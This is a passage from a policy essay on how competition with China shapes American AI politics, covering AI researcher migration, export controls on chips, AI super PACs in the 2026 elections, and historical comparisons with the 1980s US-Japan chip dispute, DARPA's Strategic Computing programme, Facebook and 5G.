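ITIF (2025) gives the figures for 2019, and Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives those for 2022. Both sets match MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which puts the two countries' combined share at 58 per cent in 2019 and 75 per cent in the update.

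Most Chinese AI researchers who came to America have stayed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in America through 2018 remained for at least five years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) revisited MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 people, 100 of whom had taken their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions. The New York Times reported that 87 of those 100 were still doing research at American universities or companies in 2025, after six years of worsening relations between the two countries.

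Carnegie's result is reassuring about researchers who were already established in America in 2019, but it can't show whether younger ones still want to come. Newer figures suggest that fewer do. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly 70 per cent of researchers with Chinese first degrees were still in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. About three-fifths had stayed there for further study. Better universities and well-paid jobs in China could explain much of this, even if American hostility played no part.

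A few prominent people have also gone back to China. CNBC (2026) reports that Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, left in February 2025 to lead research at ByteDance's Seed lab, and that Alibaba reportedly hired Hao Zhou from DeepMind to work on Qwen. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked at Meta and Google Brain. Companies often poach one another's staff, and CNBC gives no sign that American rhetoric drove any of these moves.

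### Yao Shunyu's departure

Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had studied at Tsinghua University and Stanford, joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024 and worked on Claude's training. He resigned on 19 September 2025, 15 days after the company announced its ownership rule. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40 per cent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially that announcement, which called China an adversarial nation. He describes his other reasons as more complicated and mostly confidential.

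Yao thought most of his colleagues would disagree with the statement too, but he saw no way to stay. He still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI. He objected to the company's words, and didn't mention the ban on Chinese-owned customers or report that anyone at Anthropic had treated him badly.

Ten days later he joined Google DeepMind, so Anthropic lost him but he stayed in America. Tech Buzz China (2026) points out that another well-known AI researcher from the same Tsinghua class, also called Yao Shunyu, now works at Tencent. Anyone who confuses the two would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's statements drove a scientist to a Chinese company.

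Anthropic's wording has since become more careful. In its May 2026 paper, the company directs its criticism at the Communist Party and says it "deeply respects the Chinese people". That distinction matters to Chinese employees, who can dislike the party and still object to hearing the whole country called an adversary.

### Security, talent and fairness

Labs have good reason to check staff carefully. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were becoming more aggressive in stealing American AI. An employee with access to model weights could take far more in an afternoon than a distiller could learn from a million exchanges.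 Beijing can also put pressure on a Chinese citizen whose parents live in China more easily than on an American with no family there.

Nationality is a poor way to find the few people who would steal. Imagine a lab with 1,000 researchers, of whom 380 are Chinese citizens, and suppose that five of the 380 would pass secrets to Beijing. Banning Chinese citizens would remove those five and 375 honest colleagues, more than a third of the lab, and would miss any American or European willing to sell secrets. The lab could instead limit who can copy the weights, record every access and investigate odd behaviour. These measures would apply to all 1,000 researchers, and far fewer would lose their jobs. For the most sensitive work, the lab could also examine each person's ties to foreign governments, which is more intrusive but at least based on the individual.

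Researchers removed by a ban could also end up working for Chinese labs. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that Washington pays too little attention to how much America has gained by attracting Chinese talent, and too much to whether American universities trained it. Anthropic's own paper lists talent among the reasons Chinese labs have stayed close. If that is right, pushing experienced researchers and their knowledge towards China would shorten the lead Amodei wants to protect. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes growing anti-China sentiment in Silicon Valley, so some researchers might leave even without a formal ban.

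Ownership is easier to defend as a ground for exclusion, because a government can give orders to a parent company, which can give orders to its subsidiary. The burden also falls on an organisation, which can change its shareholders or buy another model, while a person can't change where he was born. A rule based on location is fair in a different way, since it treats an American in Shanghai like anyone else there, but it is the easiest to evade. It also shuts out ordinary Chinese users, including people their government censors. In 2024 Amodei hoped democracies might use AI to offer such people information their governments couldn't block, but those in China can't legitimately use his company's model to get it.

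## How competition with China joins and divides the American parties

Many members of both American parties believe that China should not overtake the United States in AI. Appealing to that belief can win support for the same policy from people who otherwise disagree about AI. One senator may expect AI to cure diseases while another expects it to put constituents out of work, yet both can vote to keep advanced chips out of China.

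Competition with China unites the parties best on policies that place little burden on most Americans, such as chip controls. It tends to fail to unite them when Americans would have to give up a legal protection or live beside a data centre. People who see the same threat can also disagree about how to respond, as Republicans did in 2026 over whether selling chips to China would help America stay ahead.

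### One policy, several reasons

Limits on chip sales to China began under the first Trump administration and became much broader under President Biden. Lawfare describes a years-long bipartisan consensus that America had to restrict China's access to the best AI chips to keep its technological edge. Defence hawks and people worried about AI safety could both support the controls without having to persuade each other. The hawks could support them to keep chips out of Chinese weapons, and those worried about safety could do so, as Amodei does, to gain time for careful work.

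In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027, and that such systems would then quickly build superintelligence. He thought the labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could easily steal them, and he expected the US government to take charge of AI development, much as it had with the atomic bomb. His case could appeal both to readers who feared Beijing and to readers who feared runaway AI, since both could want well-guarded labs and a healthy American lead.

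That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI and fund long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The timing doesn't prove that Aschenbrenner persuaded the commission. He wanted America to use part of its lead to work on safety, while the commission's recommendation was about reaching AGI first. Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint the commissioners, who could agree on that goal without settling how anyone would control the result.

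### What senators did with the argument

Leach looked for shared beliefs of this kind in the six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of about three lines by theme. Industry witnesses, and then senators, often expressed three beliefs: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies serve the nation by building it.

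Witnesses supported the third belief by citing China in arguments for restraint in making rules. William Dally of Nvidia presented China as a competitor and told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned them against copying China's state-driven style of regulation.

Leach concludes that senators took up this way of thinking from industry, but the quotations are weak evidence for that. Senator Coons voiced worries about Chinese values at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Every senator Leach quotes is a Democrat, so the study can't show that the two parties shared the belief. It does show that Democrats were using the argument well before Republicans took control of the Senate.

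Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called its hearing of 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said America should beat China by innovating faster and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to beat China, but she asked the witnesses about federal technical standards. Altman was the only witness who thought them unnecessary.

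On the same day, Axios (2025) published lines from a new television advertisement by the American Edge Project, a tech advocacy group that was spending at least $1 million on it. The group told viewers that "America can't lose this race to China" and that China's vision was one of censorship and control. Cruz and Cantwell could both have agreed with the quoted lines, since none of them mentions a law to pass or repeal.

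Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, has a name for the step that Cruz took and Cantwell didn't. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules in order to win the AI race. He thinks it depends on three assumptions and rejects them all:

- *The lead will last.* Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months.
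- *Rules slow companies down a lot.* He replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.
- *Extra speed adds more to national security than the rules would.* He replies that deregulation would help hackers, propagandists and makers of biological weapons everywhere.

Abiri's reply about the lead is the weakest, because a small percentage gap can still represent months of work. Scott Alexander estimates that safety tests would shorten America's lead by only days, which supports Abiri's reply about slowness.

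Abiri also shows that Democrats cited competition with China to argue for regulation. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game" for AI as he launched his own framework for regulating it. In his farewell address, President Biden called for safeguards and said that America, not China, must lead. Fear of China was bipartisan, but the Regulation Sacrifice was mainly a position of Republicans and technology companies. Abiri goes too far when he says that linking AI leadership to security creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", since nearly the whole Senate resisted that argument less than two months after Cruz's hearing.

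### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters warned that without the ban, America would lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Senators were less united than the vote count suggests. Cruz had led the effort to keep the ban and voted to remove it once he had lost. The decisive opposition came from his own party. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with him on a shorter ban, then abandoned the deal because she thought it would endanger state laws that protect children and musicians. Republican governors had also objected to the federal government overriding their states' laws.

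Blackburn is a critic of Beijing, and she could oppose the ban without doubting that China was a threat. She had to decide whether a possible gain in the race with China was worth losing protections her constituents already had, a choice she had never faced with chip controls. The vote is good evidence that the China argument isn't enough by itself to pass an unpopular domestic policy, but we can learn little from it about how much senators worried about China.

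### Republicans on both sides of the chip trade

In the second Trump administration, the old consensus on chips broke down too. The administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, and supporters presented the sales as a way to compete with China. As Lawfare explains, the administration thought America would gain more from the revenue than from leaving the market to Chinese chipmakers. Other supporters, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), said that these weren't the most advanced chips and that selling them would keep Beijing dependent on American technology.

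Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drew the opposite conclusion. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he called Nvidia's chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and described Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. His bill would let Congress review chip exports as it reviews arms sales. It would also ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

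David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill, but the committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). On the same day it voted 47 to 0 for a report on China's AI capabilities. Before the vote on the bill, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had offered the committee's Republicans a way to vote against the president's policy without seeming to oppose his goals. The fact sheet it sent them argued that the bill would support Trump's own AI plan by speeding up exports to allies.

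Someone was also paying to win over Trump's supporters on the other side. According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, more than 80 influencers on X probably took money to promote articles about AI, and few disclosed it. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the administration's chip policy. One, about the H200 sales, was headlined "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance". Model Republic linked the posts through shared tracking links, so the evidence of payment is circumstantial for most of them.

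By September, Democrats were attacking Trump for being too soft on China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a news conference that Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington to put pressure on the president. PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Jim Banks accused Jensen Huang of dismissing national security warnings at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December. Banks later called it "the most bipartisan hearing I've ever been a part of", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* found many Republicans ready to support a bill.

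But Banks was still urging the Senate to pass export controls more than ten months after Mast's committee voted. Members of both parties in Congress had largely agreed on a remedy, but the president, who also wanted to beat China, preferred a different one.

| Who | What they want done to stay ahead of China |
|---|---|
| Ted Cruz (Republican) | Spare AI developers from European-style rules |
| Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Write federal technical standards |
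| Chuck Schumer (Democrat) | Regulate AI in a way that encourages innovation |
| Trump administration | Sell China some advanced chips and take a share of the revenue |
| Brian Mast and Jim Banks (Republicans) | Put tighter legal limits on chip sales |

### China in the 2026 campaign

The AI industry's political donors were also divided over the remedy. They gave mainly through two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. One network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. It wants a single, light federal law to override state ones. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI Factions* that the network believes regulation protects established companies and helps China.

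Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, planned to spend at least $10 million advertising that agenda. In Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), Leading the Future's leaders accused their opponents of undermining "the nation's ability to lead".

The rival network, Public First, wants binding safety rules, and Anthropic has given $40 million to a related nonprofit. When Anthropic announced its first donation in February 2026, it listed chip controls to keep America ahead of "its authoritarian adversaries" among the policies it supported, and added that "these policies aren't partisan". In a later announcement, it called the democracies' lead "tenuous". Leading the Future was citing China as a reason to avoid regulation, while Public First's main donor supported regulation and cited China as a reason to restrict chip exports.

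Public First took the China message to Republican voters in particular. It planned advertisements promoting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for his support of export controls on AI chips, according to The Spokesman-Review. In July its nonprofit arm began a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

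Many of the networks' other advertisements had nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Money from Leading the Future paid for one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also changed their tone on Trump to suit the audience. The strategists apparently thought voters cared more about Trump than about who was winning the AI race. They may have been right, but their choice made the elections a poor test of the China message.

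The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Bores lost, but that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

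After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the November election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The results in the table come from Gage, who also covers two groups that campaigned against candidates they considered friendly to the AI industry.

| Group | Use of the China argument | Result in November 2026 |
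|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Regulation helps China | Lost all three of its competitive races |
| Public First | America should keep its best chips from China | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | A board member of Guardrails Alliance rejects it | All ten of their targets lost |

Ricketts was the exception among Public First's Republicans, but one senator's win in a conservative state is very little evidence that the advertisements about chips worked. The other results are also hard to interpret, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and nine of the ten candidates in the last row were Republicans. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million against two of them, Jon Husted and Roger Marshall. Both might well have lost without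 that spending.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside certain local contests. But in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both can be right, because voters can care about an issue without it changing which party they choose.

### Opposition from both kinds of populist

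Voters had a more direct choice on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Building data centres quickly is a central part of the case for beating China, and OpenAI had put infrastructure near the top of its requests to Washington since 2024. But people who live near a data centre put up with the noise and worry about their electricity bills, while the whole country shares any advantage over China. Gage finds left-wing populists and Trump supporters on the same side of this dispute. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after nicknaming her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had backed Graham with $4.8 million.

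China may also have meddled in this argument. OpenAI said that people it linked to a Chinese government contractor had used ChatGPT to make comic strips about power grids and electricity prices, and that accounts that were probably fake then posted them on X. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) notes that the accounts also linked to genuine news stories about data centres' demand for power. The operation gives the industry reason to suspect some online posts, but it doesn't show that residents were wrong about their bills or that they got the idea from China.

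Some opponents reject the China argument altogether. Chris Hyams, a former technology executive who sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, calls it a "self-serving con". In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026), he points out that the administration warning Americans about China had also reopened chip sales to China. This is a fair criticism of the administration, but it doesn't apply to Mast or Amodei, who opposed the sales.

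After the election, Democrats may need Republican support less in the House, where they will have a large majority. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Hashim wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 seats, so they would need four Republicans. A bill that combined safety tests with chip controls could give those Republicans a reason other than safety to vote for it. Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

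### What voters say about chips and China

The Ronald Reagan Institute's 2026 defence survey, published on the day of Huang's hearing, asked Americans about both the threat and the remedy. IANS reports the results:

| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| What should come first in semiconductor trade policy? | Keeping China from a military advantage in advanced AI: 64% | Letting American firms sell their technology abroad: 24% |
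| Should the government strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China? | Support: 57% | Oppose: 36% |

The question that mentions a Chinese military advantage produced a lead of 40 points, compared with 21 for the question about a specific policy. Some people who want to deny China an advantage apparently don't think strict limits are the way to do it, or dislike the trade-offs. The questions also differ in form, so that disagreement may not explain the whole gap. Banks told an audience a few days later that over 60 per cent of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips, but that figure came from the question about military advantage. Only 57 per cent had supported strict limits on selling the chips.

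Neither question shows whether hearing about China changes anyone's mind. A survey experiment could test that by asking two random groups whether Congress should override state AI laws, after telling only one group that those laws might help China win. The difference in support between the groups would measure the message's effect. A question about chips can't replace that test, because a voter can want both strict limits on chip sales and strict safety laws, as Anthropic does.

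## Earlier industries that invoked a foreign rival

AI executives have been warning Washington about China for only a few years, so nobody can yet check most of their predictions. Predictions from four earlier campaigns are old enough to check. In each, Americans who wanted something from their government said a foreign rival would gain if they didn't get it.

| | Memory chips, 1980s | Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Facebook, 2018–20 | 5G, 2018–20 |
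|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm? | Chipmakers and their trade association | A computer scientist, then a defence research agency | Facebook's leaders | Wireless companies and their trade association |
| What did they ask for? | An end to cheap Japanese chips, and more sales in Japan | Money for AI research | To stay in one piece | Airwaves, cheap antenna sites and approval for a merger |
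| What did they get? | A trade agreement, tariffs and a research subsidy | An extra $1 billion | No break-up | Most of it |
| Was the rival real? | Yes | Yes, but much weaker than Congress believed | Yes | Yes |
| What happened next? | American firms recovered, mostly in other kinds of chip | Neither country built the machines it had promised | A Chinese-owned app grew anyway | China built the bigger network |

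### Japan and the memory chip

*Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) describes how leaders of five American chip companies founded the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977, just as Japanese companies were entering their market. When chip executives told President Carter's trade representative that the Japanese were coming, he reportedly replied, "So?" The executives kept trying, and in the early 1980s Robert Noyce, the chairman of Intel, reportedly spent a fifth of his time in Washington.

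The Japanese competition was real. Between 1978 and 1986, Japan's share of the world market for DRAMs, the main memory chips in computers, rose from under 30 per cent to 75 per cent, while the American share fell from 70 per cent to 20 per cent. Japanese companies invested about 28 per cent of their sales in factories and equipment, compared with 16 per cent for American ones, and they kept investing through recessions because banks backed them. Their chips were also better. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative said the company had found far fewer defects in Japanese memory chips than in American ones.

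In a 1983 report, the association accused the Japanese government of subsidising chipmakers, organising their research and encouraging them to buy from one another. It asked Washington to announce that it would not let such practices undermine American "technological and economic leadership". Irwin finds this part of the case weak. Japan had dropped most of its formal barriers to foreign chips in 1975, and in 1986 the American government gave ten times as much money to chip research as the Japanese government did, though mainly for defence. The association had a legal reason to focus on Tokyo. It wanted to use Section 301, a provision of American trade law that Washington had until then used only against the policies of other governments, so it had no case if Japanese companies were winning through their own shrewd investments.

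In 1985 computer sales slowed and chip prices collapsed. A memory chip that had cost $31 in early 1984 cost $3 by mid-1985. Most American producers stopped making DRAMs, leaving only Texas Instruments and Micron selling them on the open market. But a government study attributed three-quarters of the American companies' lost revenue that year to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share. Japanese companies were also losing money and laying people off.

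The association filed its petition that June, asking for more sales in Japan and an end to *dumping*, which means selling abroad at an unfairly low price. Its members disagreed. Intel and AMD, which made their money selling chips, wanted limits on Japanese imports if talks failed. IBM made chips for its own computers but bought many more, so it wanted low prices. The association dropped the demand for import limits. Micron, a small Idaho company that made only memory chips, filed a dumping complaint by itself.

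Washington was also divided. The CIA worried about depending on foreign chips, while a faction in the Pentagon wanted to keep buying cheap ones from an ally. The administration took up the case largely because it needed to look tough on trade before Congress forced it to act. In May 1986 the House voted 408 to 5 to recommend action if Japan didn't agree to open its market.

### What the 1986 agreement did

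The two governments reached a deal that July. Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips in America below a "fair value", which the US Commerce Department would calculate for each company from its costs. In a secret side letter, Japan also recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. The US government treated this as a promise, though the Japanese government said it wasn't one.

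Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to set Japanese companies' prices, so it pressed them to make fewer chips. Many ignored it at first. Chips were cheaper in Asia than in America, and stories spread of traders flying them to Canada or Mexico and driving them into the United States. At a difference of $2 per chip, a car boot full of them could save a buyer more than $40,000.

On 17 April 1987 President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Irwin calls this one of the most dramatic events in postwar American trade policy. The tariffs worked in the sense that Japanese companies began obeying MITI. They made fewer chips, demand recovered, and the price of one common memory chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later.

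Japanese chipmakers gained the most. Market analysts put their 1988 profits on the newest memory chip at $1.2 billion. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) finds that the minimum price harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese companies made about 90 per cent of the memory chips whose price it propped up. The minimum price also didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips for less than their American competitors.

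Irwin cites a rough estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott of who gained and lost:

| Group | Effect |
|---|---|
| American chip buyers | Lost $1.2 billion |
| American chipmakers | Gained $260 million |
| Foreign chipmakers | Gained $835 million |
| Jobs at American chipmakers | About 2,300 more |

On these figures, America lost about $940 million overall, or roughly $400,000 for each job. By another estimate, the agreement eliminated one job in computer manufacturing for every job it saved in memory chips. A supercomputer subcommittee of FCCSET, a council that coordinated federal science policy, wrote that the agreement had created "very serious problems" for American computer makers.

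Those companies did not form their own lobby until 1989. They got the minimum prices removed when the agreement came up for renewal in 1991. By then, Senator Max Baucus was calling the agreement a success because it had stopped the dumping (Senate Finance Committee announcement, 1991).

The market-share target fared better, although it was met a year late. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from less than 9 per cent in 1986 to 20.2 per cent at the end of 1992. Irwin thinks pressure from MITI and a greater American presence in Japan probably explain most of the rise.

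American companies never went back to making DRAMs in any number. High prices brought South Korean companies such as Samsung into the market faster, and Samsung later overtook Toshiba as the largest producer. Intel and others did well from microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, which turned out to be more profitable than the DRAMs they had fought over. From 1988 to 1992, sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20 per cent a year, while memory sales grew by about 7 per cent.

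### Sematech

Chipmakers also wanted help with research. In 1987 they founded Sematech, a consortium to improve the machines and methods for making chips, and it soon had 14 members. The Defense Department paid about half of its $200 million annual budget. Foreign-owned companies could not join. Flamm and Wang note in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the consortium turned away NEC, a Japanese company with a factory in the United States.

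Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 per cent, and one with sales of $3 billion would have paid 0.5 per cent. Smaller companies complained that they couldn't afford to join a body that their own government was subsidising.

In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) examined what the public got for its money from Sematech. They considered two ways the consortium might work. It might commit companies to research they would otherwise leave to others because competitors would share the benefit. Members would then spend more on research in total, and a subsidy would make sense. Or it might save companies from repeating one another's work. If 14 companies each need the same $1 million experiment, running it once saves $13 million. Members would then spend less on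 research and have good reason to share the work without a subsidy.

Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of 71 American chip companies, six of which had been members of Sematech, allowing for differences between companies and years. They found that Sematech led its members to cut research spending by about $300 million a year, and concluded that it mostly prevented duplicate research.

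Flamm and Wang object that the result is only marginally significant and doesn't settle whether the subsidy was justified. Sharing the early stages of a project may make later stages worth pursuing, which can lead to research that would not otherwise have happened. Members could also have been learning just as much while spending less. Flamm and Wang point out that members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is good evidence that Sematech was useful to them, but it also suggests that by then, at least, they didn't need the government's money.

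Many people in the industry gave Sematech some credit for the American recovery of the 1990s. Irwin and Klenow thought this claim extremely difficult to test and didn't try. The consortium began at about the same time as the trade agreement and the boom in microprocessors, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

### The Fifth Generation

In the early 1980s the Japanese government also announced the Fifth Generation project, a plan to build a new kind of computer that would use software based on formal logic to work out what a user wanted and then do it. It was the first foreign AI programme to frighten Congress, and it helped an American agency get money for a programme of its own.

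*Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) describes how Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher long funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, visited Japan and then wrote a book with Pamela McCorduck warning that the Japanese were about to dominate AI. Other computer scientists called him Chicken Little, but Congress believed him. "The era of reasoning machines is inevitable," he told a House committee, and he named DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond. Teknowledge and Intellicorp, two companies he had helped found, later won contracts from DARPA's new Strategic Computing programme.

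DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and his colleague Robert Kahn had also been to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind in AI and heading in the wrong direction. Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. The argument was so effective that when DARPA asked for $50 million to start the programme, a senior congressional aide complained that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese and told it to spend substantially more.

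DARPA had military reasons for the Strategic Computing Initiative as well as the rivalry with Japan. *Strategic Computing* (1983) presents the programme as a response to "critical problems in defense", and the agency promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. But Roland judges that fear of Japan did the most to persuade Congress to support the programme, and that Cooper and Kahn believed in that argument less than in any other they made.

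A year after funding began, two distinguished members of a Pentagon advisory panel said that AI wasn't ready to deliver what DARPA was promising. One of them, Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists". They were largely right. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research over ten years without achieving machine intelligence. The programme did produce some remarkable technical successes, and its leaders redirected what remained of it towards building faster computers.

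Japan's Fifth Generation project did no better. According to a June 1992 New York Times report, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the government had spent $400 million, missed many of its goals and was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, but it had chosen its technology in 1982, and the computer industry had since turned to other technologies.

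The United States spent two and a half times as much as Japan to answer a programme that American experts did not think was a threat. The money wasn't all wasted, and fear of Japan may have led to funding for research that deserved support for other reasons. But Congress had no way of knowing that the people asking for the money didn't believe their most effective argument.

### Facebook and the race to 5G

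On 10 April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about a leak of Facebook users' data. He left his notes on the table during a break, and a photographer photographed them. Barr, in *Facebook's China Argument Revealed in Zuckerberg's Hearing Notes*, quotes the answer Zuckerberg had prepared in case anyone asked about breaking up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg made the argument in an interview that summer, according to Firstpost's *Breaking up Facebook will allow China's tech firms in, says Mark Zuckerberg*.

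Mark Zuckerberg's deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, invoked China in May 2019, after one of Facebook's co-founders called for the company to be broken up. She told CNBC that people worried about the size of American technology companies should remember that Chinese ones were "not going to be broken up". The columnist Rob Cox replied that Tencent and Alibaba had already spun off their music and financial businesses. Sandberg also made a better argument, which didn't depend on China, that a break-up wouldn't fix the problems people were worried about (Inquirer, *Facebook breakup could boost China rivals*).

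Zuckerberg had tried to bring Facebook to China a few years earlier, and he cited China as a reason to protect the company only after that effort failed. Fortune's *Facebook whistleblower undercuts Zuckerberg's China defense against breaking up big tech* (2021) notes that he lectured in Chinese at a Beijing university and jogged through the smog in Tiananmen Square, and that Facebook reportedly spent years on a censored version of its service for Chinese users.

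Yet he was right that a Chinese company could challenge Facebook. ByteDance did so with TikTok within a few years, even though Facebook still owned Instagram and WhatsApp. In December 2020 the US government sued to break Facebook up. It lost in November 2025, largely because the judge thought that Facebook and Instagram now had to compete with TikTok and YouTube.

The wireless companies were making their own case at the same time. In April 2018 their trade association, CTIA, published a ranking of countries' readiness for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, with China narrowly first and the United States third. CTIA said America needed to release more airwaves and make it easier to put up antennas. That September the Federal Communications Commission limited what cities could charge for small antennas, in most cases to $270 a year each, and required cities to decide on applications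 within 60 or 90 days. T-Mobile and Sprint said they needed to merge to build a national 5G network quickly, and the government let them. In 2019 CTIA announced that America had caught up with China.

The wireless companies supported only some of the policies that might beat China. In January 2018 someone leaked a White House proposal for the government to build a secure national 5G network itself, to guard against Chinese spying and Chinese dominance of the equipment market. CTIA, the companies' trade group, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission both rejected it.

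China was strongest in equipment. Huawei made more of it than anyone else, and no large American company made the radio equipment that mobile networks depend on. Cheaper antenna sites and a merger between two phone companies did not change that. These measures also failed to win the race as CTIA defined it, since China had more than four million 5G base stations by the end of 2024, many times the American number. It is hard to identify anything Americans lost as a result.

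### How far the comparison with AI goes

Japan really was taking the memory-chip market, but the main remedy moved money from American computer makers to Japanese chipmakers. The same could happen with AI, so it matters whom a remedy would hurt and whether it would slow the rival. Tighter chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales and might slow Chinese labs. An exemption from state AI laws would hurt the people those laws protect. It would slow Chinese labs only if American labs first got faster and then kept what they learned to themselves.

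The computer makers took more than two years to organise against a policy that was hurting them. Companies with an interest in open AI models have organised much faster. Nvidia and its allies published their letter on open weights before the Trump administration had banned anything.

In *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war*, Bown writes that the chip industry played a leading role in the fight with Japan but was reluctant in the trade war with China, which he describes as someone else's fight. In the 1980s, American chipmakers wanted their government to help them sell more to Japan. Washington now blocks sales they could otherwise make to China, and some of the strongest support for that policy comes from Anthropic, a chip buyer.

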